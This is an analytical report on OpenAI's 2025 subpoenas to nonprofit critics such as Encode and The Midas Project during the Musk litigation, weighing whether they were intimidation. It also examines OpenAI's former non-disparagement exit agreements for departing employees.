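| Encode | Early August 2025 | Filed an amicus brief supporting some of Musk's arguments | Opposed the restructuring and worked for SB 53 |
| The Midas Project | From August 19, 2025 | Filed no brief | Published *The OpenAI Files* and organized an open letter on the restructuring |
| San Francisco Foundation | By October 20, 2025 | None reported | Asked California's attorney general to protect the nonprofit's assets |
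| Ekō | By October 20, 2025 | Filed no brief | Ran a petition to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission |
| Future of Life Institute | October 2, 2025 | None reported | Campaigned on large-scale risks from AI |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | By October 20, 2025 | Filed no brief | Took part in *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter against the restructuring |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | By October 20, 2025 | None reported | Petitioned against the restructuring |

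An amicus brief is a written argument that an outsider files to help a court decide a legal question. Encode's was about whether blocking the restructuring would serve the public interest. Page wrote that Ekō, The Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had not filed one, and he did not discuss the other three groups. Kwon justified the Encode subpoena by saying that the group had inserted itself into the lawsuit. He gave a broader reason for the others, saying that they had campaigned against the restructuring, as Musk had, and that this raised questions about who was paying them.

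The Future of Life Institute has the best-known link to Musk of the seven nonprofits. He gave it $10 million for AI safety research in 2015. That donation is weak evidence of a joint campaign in 2025, but it explains why OpenAI asked other groups about the institute by name.

Judith Bell, chief impact officer of the San Francisco Foundation, said that foundation staff met OpenAI representatives months before the subpoena to ask about the restructuring, and told them that the foundation had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. OpenAI still asked about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta in the subpoena, and demanded everything the foundation held on OpenAI's structure and governance.

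The seven groups were a small part of the opposition. *List of petitions against OpenAI's for-profit move*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also names Public Citizen, Meta, a group of California nonprofits, and former employees who filed a brief in Musk's case.

### The nine requests to Encode

Kwon published the list of documents that OpenAI had asked Encode for, so that people could "judge for themselves what this was really focused on". Several requests use the phrase "You or ENCODE", which suggests that he posted the version addressed to Calvin. The table paraphrases all nine requests, using "Musk" to include his companies and the people acting for him.

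| Request | What OpenAI asked for | Whose involvement it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything about Musk's part in founding Encode | Musk |
| 2 | Everything about coordination on Encode's lobbying, public statements or policy positions concerning OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg, Future of Life Institute |
| 3 | All communications with the listed people and groups about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg, Future of Life Institute |
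| 4 | Everything about actual or possible donations, loans or investments | Musk |
| 5 | Documents showing every source of Encode's funding, with names, amounts and dates | Anyone |
| 6 | Everything about OpenAI's governance or structure and any possible change to it | Anyone |
| 7 | Everything about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | Anyone |
| 8 | Everything about Musk's part in an open letter to OpenAI on the restructuring | Musk |
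| 9 | Everything about the February 2025 bid, or any other bid for OpenAI or its assets | Anyone, but only about bids |

Requests 1, 4 and 8 closely fit OpenAI's stated purpose. If Musk had founded Encode, funded it or helped with its open letter, that would have been evidence of the indirect campaign OpenAI alleged. If he had done none of these things, Encode could say so in a sentence. Calvin did, saying that Musk did not fund Encode and that the group had never spoken to him.

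Requests 2 and 3 covered messages that had nothing to do with Musk. Encode and the Future of Life Institute both work on the risks of advanced AI, so they could easily have exchanged messages about OpenAI for other reasons, and OpenAI requested all of them. Request 9 was not limited to Musk either, but a policy group with three employees was unlikely to have many documents about corporate takeovers.

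In Request 5, OpenAI asked only for documents "sufficient to show" the funding, so a list of donors might have satisfied it. The request still raised a privacy problem, because donors to a group that criticizes a powerful company may not want that company to know their names. The Supreme Court has protected donors as well as members. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state.

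OpenAI would have had a good argument for asking about every donor if it already had some reason to suspect a particular one. If Musk had sent money through an intermediary, Encode might have answered request 4 honestly without knowing where the money came from, and OpenAI could have found the connection only in a full list. But Page wrote that OpenAI had given no basis for assuming a link to Musk beyond the groups' opposition to the restructuring. He added that Encode's brief already contained information about who had funded that work.

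Request 6 is harder to defend because OpenAI did not need Encode's documents to learn about its own governance. Encode could add only what outsiders thought of the restructuring and planned to do about it. Some of that would be relevant if Musk had directed the plans, but requests 2 and 3 already covered his involvement. However, OpenAI did not write this request specifically for its critics. It also sought Meta's communications about the restructuring, so its lawyers may have been working from a common list.

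In request 7, OpenAI asked for all documents on SB 53, "including" any that concerned Musk, so the request was not limited to documents about him. Calvin understood it to cover his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. SB 53 was not at issue in the Musk case, and the legislature was still considering it when the deputy came to Calvin's door.

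Kwon answered that "all" is standard language in a subpoena, and that the lawyers on each side then negotiate the scope down. Much litigation does work this way, and OpenAI's narrower second request to Meta is an example. But this doesn't explain why request 7 covered SB 53 at all. OpenAI's lawyers could have limited that request to Musk by deleting its first half, as they had limited request 8 to his part in the open letter.

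OpenAI made similar demands of the other recipients. It asked The Midas Project for all its sources of funding and for everything about OpenAI's governance and possible investments in the company. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organization and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring. The subpoena did not mention SB 53. OpenAI asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills, AB 501 and SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. AB 501 would originally have blocked OpenAI's conversion, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises to Serve Public Good*.

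### The August 2025 order

In late August 2025, a magistrate judge, who handles matters such as discovery disputes for the district judge, restricted OpenAI's discovery in the Musk case. Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported that the judge blocked further discovery into Musk's $97.4 billion offer and ruled that this subject, along with any involvement by Meta and Zuckerberg, "must wait".

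The order arose from OpenAI's attempt to get documents from Meta. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025), Musk's lawyers said that they and xAI had already given OpenAI documents about the bid, and that OpenAI's "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to the current phase of the case. The judge had earlier allowed OpenAI to pursue the subject, but reconsidered after seeing how much discovery the company was "attempting to drive through this opening", according to the order quoted in The Verge.

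The judge postponed discovery on one topic and criticized how far OpenAI had tried to take it. The ruling was not specifically about the nonprofit subpoenas. Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI for its behavior in discovery "more broadly", which is reasonable if readers notice that "more broadly" means beyond those subpoenas. Mowshowitz goes too far by citing the same criticism as a direct answer to Kwon's account of the Encode subpoena.

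The order overlapped with some of OpenAI's requests to Encode. Request 9 was about the bid, and requests 2 and 3 covered Meta and Zuckerberg, so Encode could have cited the order if OpenAI had pressed those requests. The order would have helped less against the demands about Encode's donors, its documents on OpenAI's governance and its work on SB 53. Encode would have had to argue that those requests were irrelevant, too burdensome or an intrusion on private association.

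OpenAI subpoenaed the Future of Life Institute about five weeks after the order. OpenAI was free to send another subpoena on a different topic, but it already knew that a judge in the case objected to the scope of its discovery. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's cofounder and executive director, said the subpoenas to the institute and Tegmark were "quite broad", like those to Encode and others.

### What the subpoenas cost

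Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin estimated saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project took in less than $75,000 the previous year, so a legal bill of tens of thousands of dollars would have taken a large part of its budget. Johnston said that OpenAI could have looked up the group's income in its public tax filing, and that if Musk was funding it, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it".

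The cost of staff time is harder to estimate. Someone has to preserve the relevant messages, search for them and explain them to a lawyer, even if the lawyer then objects to handing them over. Johnston was the only person available to do this at The Midas Project. Grimmelmann, the Cornell law professor, said that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

None of the insurers Johnston approached would cover The Midas Project, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He told The Verge that the subpoena "kind of made us uninsurable". Nothing suggests that OpenAI expected insurers to refuse. But a group without insurance has more to lose from any later dispute, even if it never hands over a document.

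Full compliance would have cost The Midas Project money and given OpenAI private information about the group's sources and supporters. *The OpenAI Files*, the group's 50-page report on OpenAI's history, drew on confidential conversations with former employees and other people close to the company. OpenAI would have received those conversations, along with private information about people who had signed the group's open letter, which attracted more than 10,000 signatures. Johnston's sources stood to lose the most if he complied, but they had no part in the decision.

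Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Bell complained that the subpoenas drew attention away from the restructuring, and told The Verge that they were "a bit of a distraction technique".

Several recipients continued to criticize OpenAI in public. Johnston discussed the subpoenas at length in *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*, a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, which OpenAI had also subpoenaed. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that in 2026 Bell was still questioning whether the OpenAI Foundation could act independently of the business.

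### Objections, silence and the verdict

Encode refused to produce documents. Calvin said the group sent OpenAI a formal objection stating that Musk did not fund Encode and that it would not hand over private communications. "They have not said anything since," he told Goldman in October 2025. Kwon wrote that the lawyers on both sides had been civil and professional, and that Encode's counsel had denied having some of the material and refused to respond about the rest. Both accounts can be true if the civil exchanges came before the final objection.

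Kwon also wrote, "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." Neither he nor Calvin described any motion to compel, so OpenAI seems not to have challenged Encode's objection in court, though it had challenged Meta's. Lawyers told Johnston that he did not have to produce everything OpenAI had asked for, and as of October 20 he had not done so. The other five groups said less publicly about their responses, and some may have handed over documents.

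The Future of Life Institute received its subpoena eight days before Kwon declared discovery closed. Under Rule 45, it could have had up to 14 days to object.

OpenAI did not take Encode to court, so no judge decided whether the company was entitled to the group's donor list or its files on SB 53. Encode's objection was enough to end the matter, and objecting costs much less than a court fight. But the group could not have known in August that OpenAI would drop the matter, so it had to prepare for a court fight anyway.

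The Musk case went to trial in the spring of 2026. In *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California left the jury to decide whether Musk had filed each of his claims in time. The magistrate judge had put off the subject of Musk's takeover bid, but it came up at trial by accident. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination on April 30, which opened the way to wide-ranging evidence about the offer.

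In May the jury found against Musk on his claims against OpenAI. The verdict did not settle whether he had secretly backed any of the seven nonprofits. OpenAI has not published evidence that he backed Encode or The Midas Project, and both groups deny that he did.

No new OpenAI subpoenas to critics appear to have come to light in 2026. PBS News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as its IPO looms* (2026) reported that OpenAI itself received a subpoena that June from several states investigating the safety of its chatbot's users. There may be subpoenas to critics that have not been made public. The public learned of the 2025 subpoenas mainly because the recipients chose to talk, and Calvin waited about two months before telling his full story.

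## Were the subpoenas intimidation?

Nathan Calvin and Jason Kwon agree about most of what OpenAI did to Encode but disagree about why OpenAI did it. Calvin says OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Kwon says OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind those critics. Intimidation is a narrower charge than retaliation because it requires an intent to frighten.

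### OpenAI's case

In posts that Mowshowitz reproduces, Kwon's first premise is that Musk was a litigant "trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit". Kwon's second premise is that other groups then took Musk's side without fully disclosing who paid for them. Encode had been one of the first outsiders to file in support of Musk, which Kwon found strange for a safety organization. Several others, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns that backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring.

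Kwon's third premise is that asking such groups about coordination is routine. He wrote that a subpoena assigns no fault, and that a group with nothing relevant can say so. He added that OpenAI had been asking for some time who funded Encode's work on the lawsuit and on SB 53. The Decoder quotes Ann O'Leary, the OpenAI lawyer, as saying that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". Kwon considered the word "all" in the requests standard opening language, and thought critics had focused on it and ignored the hundreds of other words that made the real concern clear.

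The litigator Ray Seilie has added that a company bent on harassment would have demanded depositions, in which witnesses answer a lawyer's questions under oath. A day of hostile questioning would have been worse for Calvin than document requests. But federal rules allow each side only ten depositions unless the other side or the judge agrees to more, so OpenAI had good reason to save them for central witnesses whether or not it wanted to harass Encode.

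The second premise is the weak one. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, replied to Kwon that most of the AI safety community was already skeptical of OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure. If so, a safety group would probably have opposed the restructuring with or without Musk's money, so its opposition is very little evidence that he was funding the group. Encode (2024) had also explained its reasons in a press release when it filed its brief, with supporting statements from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The release fully explained why a safety group would side with Musk on this one issue, and OpenAI could have read it.

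### The critics' case

Calvin wrote that if OpenAI had only asked Encode about its funders and its contacts with Musk, "maybe you could argue it was in good faith". He objected that OpenAI also demanded his private messages about SB 53, a bill the legislature was still debating. OpenAI had an interest in the bill. Kwon said the company did not oppose it and had only suggested ways to harmonize it with other rules. But Goldman reports that OpenAI urged Newsom's office to treat developers as compliant if they had already signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined certain international frameworks. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the law's main requirements.

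Michael Page, the former litigator, disputed the claim that the subpoenas were routine. Filing an amicus brief had not made Encode a party to the case. Nonprofits file such briefs all the time, he wrote, and it is "HIGHLY unusual to subpoena them" for doing so. Delaware's attorney general had also filed one, and Page joked that she should expect a subpoena next.

The brief also doesn't explain why the other six of the seven recipients were subpoenaed, since none of them had a reported part in the lawsuit. One of the six, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, was indirectly connected to the case because its founder, Tyler Whitmer, signed the brief as Encode's lawyer. That links the two critics to each other, but not to Musk. Page observed that all the recipients he knew of had publicly criticized Musk. A front group might criticize its backer to hide the connection, but that seems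 unlikely for a watchdog with one employee.

The critics' last premise is that the subpoenas did harm whether or not OpenAI won anything, since, as Grimmelmann had noted, fighting a subpoena costs a nonprofit about as much as answering it. Page called the result "an effective tax on criticism of OAI", and thought it would be the same whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone or was merely fishing for information. Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, told Goldman that it was "terrifying to have a half a trillion dollar company come after you". Gandhi's account is good evidence that the subpoenas frightened Encode's staff, but weak evidence that OpenAI intended this.

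### What Encode had disclosed

Page also claimed that OpenAI could have learned from the amicus brief who was funding Encode's effort in the Musk case. This is only partly right. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) and the brief itself state that no party's lawyer wrote any of the brief, and that nobody except Encode or its counsel contributed money intended to pay for it.

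If that statement was true, Musk did not pay for the brief. But the lawyers did not name any of Encode's donors. They would not have had to name someone who gave Encode money for general purposes, even if Encode then spent some of it on the brief. Kwon was therefore correct that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, at least in the brief, and OpenAI could not rule out indirect support from Musk based on the filing alone.

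The filing gives less support to Kwon's description of Encode as siding with Musk. Encode supported only the part of Musk's motion that asked the court to block the restructuring. Its argument relied on the public's interest in safe AI and on OpenAI's charter, including the company's promise to stop competing with a safer project that was close to building artificial general intelligence. A group could hold that position without help from Musk.

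### Applying the six indicators

The timing is consistent with either account. OpenAI served Encode while SB 53 was before the legislature. Johnston's subpoena arrived in what he called "the critical weeks" before the attorneys general of California and Delaware ruled on the restructuring. But discovery in the Musk case was open in the same months and closed by October 10, so lawyers with no interest in the bill or the restructuring would have been sending subpoenas then too. Encode had filed its brief more than seven months before it was subpoenaed, which would be a long delay if OpenAI was retaliating for the brief.

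There are few good groups to compare the subpoena recipients with, because OpenAI treated the criticism itself as grounds for suspicion. A charity that took Musk's money and never mentioned OpenAI could not have been part of a campaign against the company, so OpenAI leaving it alone would prove nothing. The critics OpenAI did not subpoena are more informative. Public Citizen opposed the restructuring and is not among the known recipients, which is mildly surprising if OpenAI was punishing opposition in general. But Public Citizen has its own litigators and would have been hard to scare.

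The subpoena to the San Francisco Foundation is the closest thing to a test of whether OpenAI chose its targets for their possible links to Musk. OpenAI sent it after the foundation's staff had already denied any tie to him. OpenAI's lawyers may not have heard about the denial or may not have believed it. But if the denial made no difference, it is harder to believe that a possible link to Musk was the main reason for choosing the foundation.

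The most damaging evidence against OpenAI is how poorly its requests fit the lawsuit. The company asked for every document about SB 53 and a full list of Encode's donors. Kwon defended this by writing that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with third parties who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". But the counterclaims were about Musk, so they entitled OpenAI to look for evidence of his conduct, not for any competitor who might be helping its critics. Page pointed out that nobody has a general legal right to learn who funds their critics.

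OpenAI knew about the criticism, since it asked Encode about an open letter by name. But it would have known whether or not it meant the subpoenas to intimidate, so its knowledge is almost no evidence either way.

Nine document requests were a small matter in a case where Musk wanted more than $100 billion, but they were a large burden for The Midas Project, which had little money and no obvious connection to Musk. OpenAI could have first sent each group a letter asking whether Musk had ever funded it. Johnston said he would have been happy to answer with a simple "man I wish". Kwon said that OpenAI had been asking about Encode's funding, but he did not claim to have asked The Midas Project.

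Kwon responded to the accusations by publishing the requests, which is more openness than most litigants offer, but he defended them without conceding that the one on SB 53 went too far. He wrote that OpenAI was "still" curious about Encode's backers and that most of its questions remained unanswered, yet the company let Encode's objection stand. If the aim was to burden Encode, serving the subpoena had already achieved that. But OpenAI was short of time and a judge had just criticized its discovery, so it might also have given up on Encode as a minor source of evidence.

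The indicators fit a motive between the two that Calvin and Kwon describe. OpenAI seems to have wanted to know who was organizing and paying for its opposition, in the legislature as well as in court, and the lawsuit gave it a way to ask. That would explain why it asked about legislation and all donors, and why it did not pursue the answers very hard. It would also match what Kwon said he wanted to know.

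On this reading, part of what OpenAI did was probably retaliation. OpenAI might have subpoenaed Encode about Musk anyway because of the brief, and Encode would have had little ground for complaint. But because of Encode's advocacy, OpenAI also made demands that had no use in the lawsuit, which made the subpoena more intrusive and more expensive to answer. There is less evidence that anyone at OpenAI set out to frighten the nonprofits.

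### The Future of Life Institute and other funding evidence

The subpoena to the Future of Life Institute is the hardest to call intimidation, because the institute had taken Musk's money, the last of it reportedly in 2021. A lawyer looking for organizations through which Musk might be acting would naturally start there. The institute also campaigns on AI policy and works with smaller groups, so it was not absurd to suspect that his money had reached other critics through it.

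Still, the most recent of this money came about four years before OpenAI sent the subpoenas, before Musk founded xAI and well before he sued. Having taken Musk's money also did not make an organization his ally. OpenAI itself received about $38 million from him, according to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*, and by 2025 the two were in court.

The order of OpenAI's requests is also a little odd. It asked Encode about the institute about two months before it subpoenaed the institute, although it had sent Max Tegmark a personal subpoena in August. If Musk's money had passed through the institute to smaller groups, the institute's grant records would have been the obvious place to look first.

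OpenAI could reasonably have subpoenaed the institute about Musk's donations and any contact with him over the bid or the lawsuit. Anthony Aguirre complained that the actual demands were much broader. OpenAI could have had a good reason to choose the institute and still have asked it for too much.

The evidence against the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity was far weaker. Its chair lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC, and The Decoder reports that the name led OpenAI to suspect a connection to Musk. The owners, an elderly couple, said the name came from their street, which used to be called Tesla Street. "Elon doesn't know anything about it," they told the San Francisco Standard.

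This episode is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it is also slight evidence that the company wanted more than a pretext, which wouldn't have required investigating who owns a critic's house. OpenAI's lawyers seem to have believed that Musk was behind at least some of the groups. That belief could have been sincere even if the evidence was poor, but it would not explain why OpenAI requested everything on SB 53.

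### Could the lawyers be to blame?

Timothy Lee, a technology journalist, suggested that OpenAI might have hired lawyers who "use scorched-earth tactics all the time" and failed to supervise them closely, in which case its leaders would not have set out to harass anyone. But he also wrote that he had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving like this. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought "scorched earth" was a large exaggeration.

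Several facts support Lee's explanation. OpenAI had sent similarly broad demands to Meta, and Kwon had to check with the outside law firm to find out about the deputy's visit to Calvin. Steven Adler, another former researcher, suspected that almost nobody at OpenAI knew what was going on. When the story broke, Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, publicly criticized the subpoenas "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". He warned that OpenAI could lose public trust if it even seemed to be targeting "the little guy". Achiam probably would not have written this about a plan that had wide support inside the company, though his post doesn't reveal who approved the subpoenas.

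The legislative requests are harder to attribute to careless lawyers. The bills OpenAI asked about differed from group to group, and it asked The Midas Project about none. Lawyers working from a standard form would have sent everyone the same list, so somebody matched the bills to the groups. It may have been a junior lawyer who read the groups' websites, or someone at OpenAI whose job was to follow California legislation.

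Some critics suspect that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had a part in the subpoenas. He has a reputation for hard political tactics, but that does not show he was involved, and the critics have not produced evidence that he was.

Even if poor supervision fully explained the subpoenas, it would not excuse the company. Lawyers act for their client, and the nonprofits faced the same demands no matter who drafted them. As Lee put it, "if you hire a bulldog lawyer and he mauls someone, that's on you!" But poor supervision would matter for motive, because leaders who did not know what their lawyers were requesting could not have used those requests to frighten critics.

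In his reply, Kwon called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation", which makes it less likely that the leaders were surprised by it. If outside lawyers had overreached without the leaders' knowledge, he could have said so and apologized. Mowshowitz, a persistent critic of OpenAI, wrote that he would have made much less of the affair if Kwon had done that. But the Musk case was still going on when Kwon replied, and admitting overreach might have helped Musk's lawyers.

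### What came out in 2026

OpenAI's general suspicion of Musk now looks better founded than it did in 2025. Gizmodo's *In Letter, OpenAI Reportedly Says Elon Musk and Meta Are Coordinating ‘Attacks’* quotes an April 2026 New Yorker story reporting that intermediaries connected to Musk, at least one of whom he had paid, had circulated dozens of pages of opposition research on Altman. Musk also asked Zuckerberg, in text messages that have come to light, whether he was open to bidding for OpenAI's intellectual property "with me and some others". OpenAI had been right to think that Musk sometimes worked through other people and that he had approached Zuckerberg. This evidence supports the requests about the two men but does not connect either of them to the nonprofits.

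The trial does not appear to have produced such a connection either. OpenAI's lawyers questioned Musk about his message to Zuckerberg. They also questioned Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money and was named in OpenAI's requests to Encode as someone who might have acted for Musk. According to Courthouse News, they asked Birchall at length about the takeover bid, and he knew about the other bidders only through lawyers. The outlet mentioned no testimony from either man about the seven groups. Stuart Russell, who had endorsed Encode's brief in 2024, was due to testify as an AI expert after Birchall, but this is not evidence that Musk backed Encode.

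OpenAI had other opportunities to name a recipient. Shortly before the trial, Kwon wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to investigate "improper" and "anti-competitive" conduct by Musk and his associates. Lia Russell's *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* describes Kwon's allegations about Musk, Zuckerberg and the investigators who had looked into Altman, but none about the nonprofits. The web page about Musk that OpenAI updated after the verdict doesn't name any of the seven groups either. The institute's old donations remain the only publicly known financial link to Musk.

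OpenAI's failure to produce a link counts against its theory but doesn't disprove it. Encode had refused to hand over documents, so OpenAI may have been unable to prove a link that existed. OpenAI also had little need to prove one at trial, because who paid for a watchdog's report in 2025 had no bearing on what the jury decided. Local News Matters reports that the jury considered Musk's claims about the charitable trust, and DW reports that it took two hours to find that he had sued too late.

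OpenAI's internal records could settle the question of motive. The most useful would be the messages in which someone first proposed each recipient and gave a reason. If a lawyer listed the groups after tracing possible payments from Musk, Kwon's account would be much stronger. It would be hard to defend if the names came from staff lobbying on SB 53, or if anyone had discussed how a subpoena might affect a group's campaigning. Earlier drafts of the requests would show who added the references to the bills, and notes from the autumn might explain why OpenAI let Encode's objection stand.

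Outsiders are unlikely to see most of this. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice, so it would cover much of the discussion about whom to subpoena. It would not ordinarily cover messages between two lobbyists about how to weaken support for a bill. If such messages exist, they could come out through a leak or another lawsuit.

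## Non-disparagement clauses

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign exit agreements that explicitly banned them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and threatened them with the loss of their vested equity if they refused. The explicit ban makes the purpose of these agreements easier to establish than OpenAI's motive for the subpoenas, which is still in dispute.

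### How the agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which gave holders a share of the company's profits and vested on a schedule in each employee's contract. According to Vox, which obtained hundreds of pages of OpenAI's documents in May 2024, employees often got most of their expected pay in equity. They assumed that the company could not take back vested equity, just as it could not take back salary it had already paid.

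Equity in a private company is hard to turn into cash. To sell theirs, OpenAI's staff had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale open to current and former employees. A separate holding company handled the equity, and its incorporation documents gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could take part in these sales. Under the same documents, former employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release (a contract giving up legal claims against their former employer) within 60 days.

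The release that OpenAI sent to departing employees covered much more than legal claims. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an essay published soon after the story broke, reproduces the release's main clauses. Signers promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI in a way calculated to harm its reputation. Disparaging statements, unlike defamatory or libelous ones, can be true, so the ban seemed to extend to accurate criticism.

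Signers also promised to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever", so they could not tell a journalist or a later employer that they had agreed not to criticize OpenAI. Anyone who broke these promises became liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, although the 60-day rule allowed much longer. When one employee asked for another week, a representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another employee wanted two more weeks and was told that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that it was "egregious and unusual" for a company to threaten equity that had already vested.

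Most departing employees gave in and signed. One man who declined and sought legal advice received new documents, in which OpenAI replaced its threat to cancel his units with a threat to exclude him from future tender offers unless he signed. If he still refused, he would keep the units but might never be able to sell them.

### What a leaver stood to lose

Suppose an engineer who earns $200,000 a year leaves OpenAI with vested units worth $2 million (both figures are invented). She has seven days to decide whether to sign. She has no particular criticism of the company in mind, but she may want to make one later.

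If she signs and stays quiet, she keeps the $2 million. If she signs and then criticizes the company, she could lose the units and owe damages. If she refuses to sign, she is free to speak, but her finances depend on whether OpenAI carries out its threat. If she puts the chance of that at 25 percent, her expected loss from refusing is $500,000, or two and a half years' salary. Even at 5 percent, it is $100,000. Most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of losing nearly all their savings.

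OpenAI could instead bar her from selling the units, which sounds milder. Vox pointed out that the company could do this and still truthfully say it had never taken back anyone's equity. If OpenAI later listed its shares on a stock exchange, she might be able to sell without its permission. If she gives that an even chance and ignores the years of waiting, a bar on sales would cost her about $1 million on average, and a 25 percent chance of a bar would cost her $250,000.

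By taking that risk, she would gain the right to make a criticism she has not yet thought of, so it is unsurprising that most people signed.

OpenAI offered departing employees only what they had already earned. The agreement may therefore have been unenforceable, because a contract normally requires each side to give something new. But the engineer would need a lawyer to tell her this, and would have a week to find one.

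### How the agreements came to light

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned in May 2024. They had led the superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems smarter than people. Leike's first public explanation was "I resigned", and people who had left earlier were not talking either. On May 17, Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) that she had seen the non-disparagement agreement for departing employees, and that even acknowledging its existence would violate it.

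Piper named one person who had refused to sign, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He confirmed publicly that by not signing he had given up what would probably have become a huge sum of money. Unlike those who had signed, he could discuss the agreement openly.

After publication, OpenAI told Piper that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not cancel it if people refused to sign. This implies that Kokotajlo kept his units after all. Piper's sources understood the statement as a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

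Altman apologized the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, that the provision should never have been in any document, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In a message to staff leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019. He said the team had caught it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay. By his account, OpenAI knew about the problem for several weeks before Piper's story but wrote to former staff only afterward.

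Piper's second report, on May 22, made the apologies look worse. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on April 10, 2023, and all three signatures on the signature page were his. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then the vice president in charge of personnel, had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the threat to vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement.

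Altman's signature shows that he had the opportunity to read the clauses but not that he read them. Chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers prepare. Kwon has less of an excuse, because a letter to departing staff is short and the threat was hard to miss. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, and the company did not answer directly.

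Todor Markov, one of twelve former staff members who backed a brief in the Musk case in April 2025, later declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how involved he was, as Fortune (2025) reported. Markov now works for Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration is one person's accusation. The signatures are documentary evidence that makes Altman's claim of ignorance harder to believe, but they do not disprove it.

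What Altman knew matters more for judging him than for judging OpenAI. Whatever he knew, company representatives were still holding departing employees to a seven-day deadline that spring.

### What OpenAI released people from

On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority of past employees" from the ban on criticism.

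The exception was for mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the other person. It covered few people, but they included some of those who knew the most about OpenAI. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper wrote that Sutskever had such an agreement and that the people who had left OpenAI to lead Anthropic probably did too.

The emails also varied. In some, OpenAI said it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which is weaker than canceling it. A man who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was still only a nonprofit and he had no equity to lose, got an email that released him only from the bans on criticizing OpenAI and recruiting its staff. He realized that he still could not admit that the agreement had existed, so he could not announce his release. He asked the personnel department for permission and got it.

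Beth Barnes, METR's head of research and a former OpenAI employee, said the legal effect of an email from OpenAI alone was unclear because her agreement could be changed only in a document that both sides had signed.

OpenAI's promise not to cancel equity also left open the possibility of blocking its sale. When Vox asked about this, a spokesperson said that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that OpenAI did not expect that to change. This would reassure someone who had joined a competitor, but it did not directly address people who had refused to sign or had criticized the company. At that point, OpenAI had not promised to give up its discretion over who could sell.

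The essay estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and found only five who had publicly reported being released. It raised the concern that OpenAI had quietly left important critics out of the releases. Piper disagreed, because about half a dozen former employees who had talked to her before the release all later told her that OpenAI had released them, and she saw nothing they had in common that would have let the company single them out. She also thought selective releases would be hard to keep secret. Her argument is convincing, especially since people had reasons to stay quiet about their release, including the one the man from 2017 faced.

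### A threat that nobody carried out

OpenAI says it has never taken away vested equity, "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". If that is true, it is unclear whether the company retaliated against anyone.

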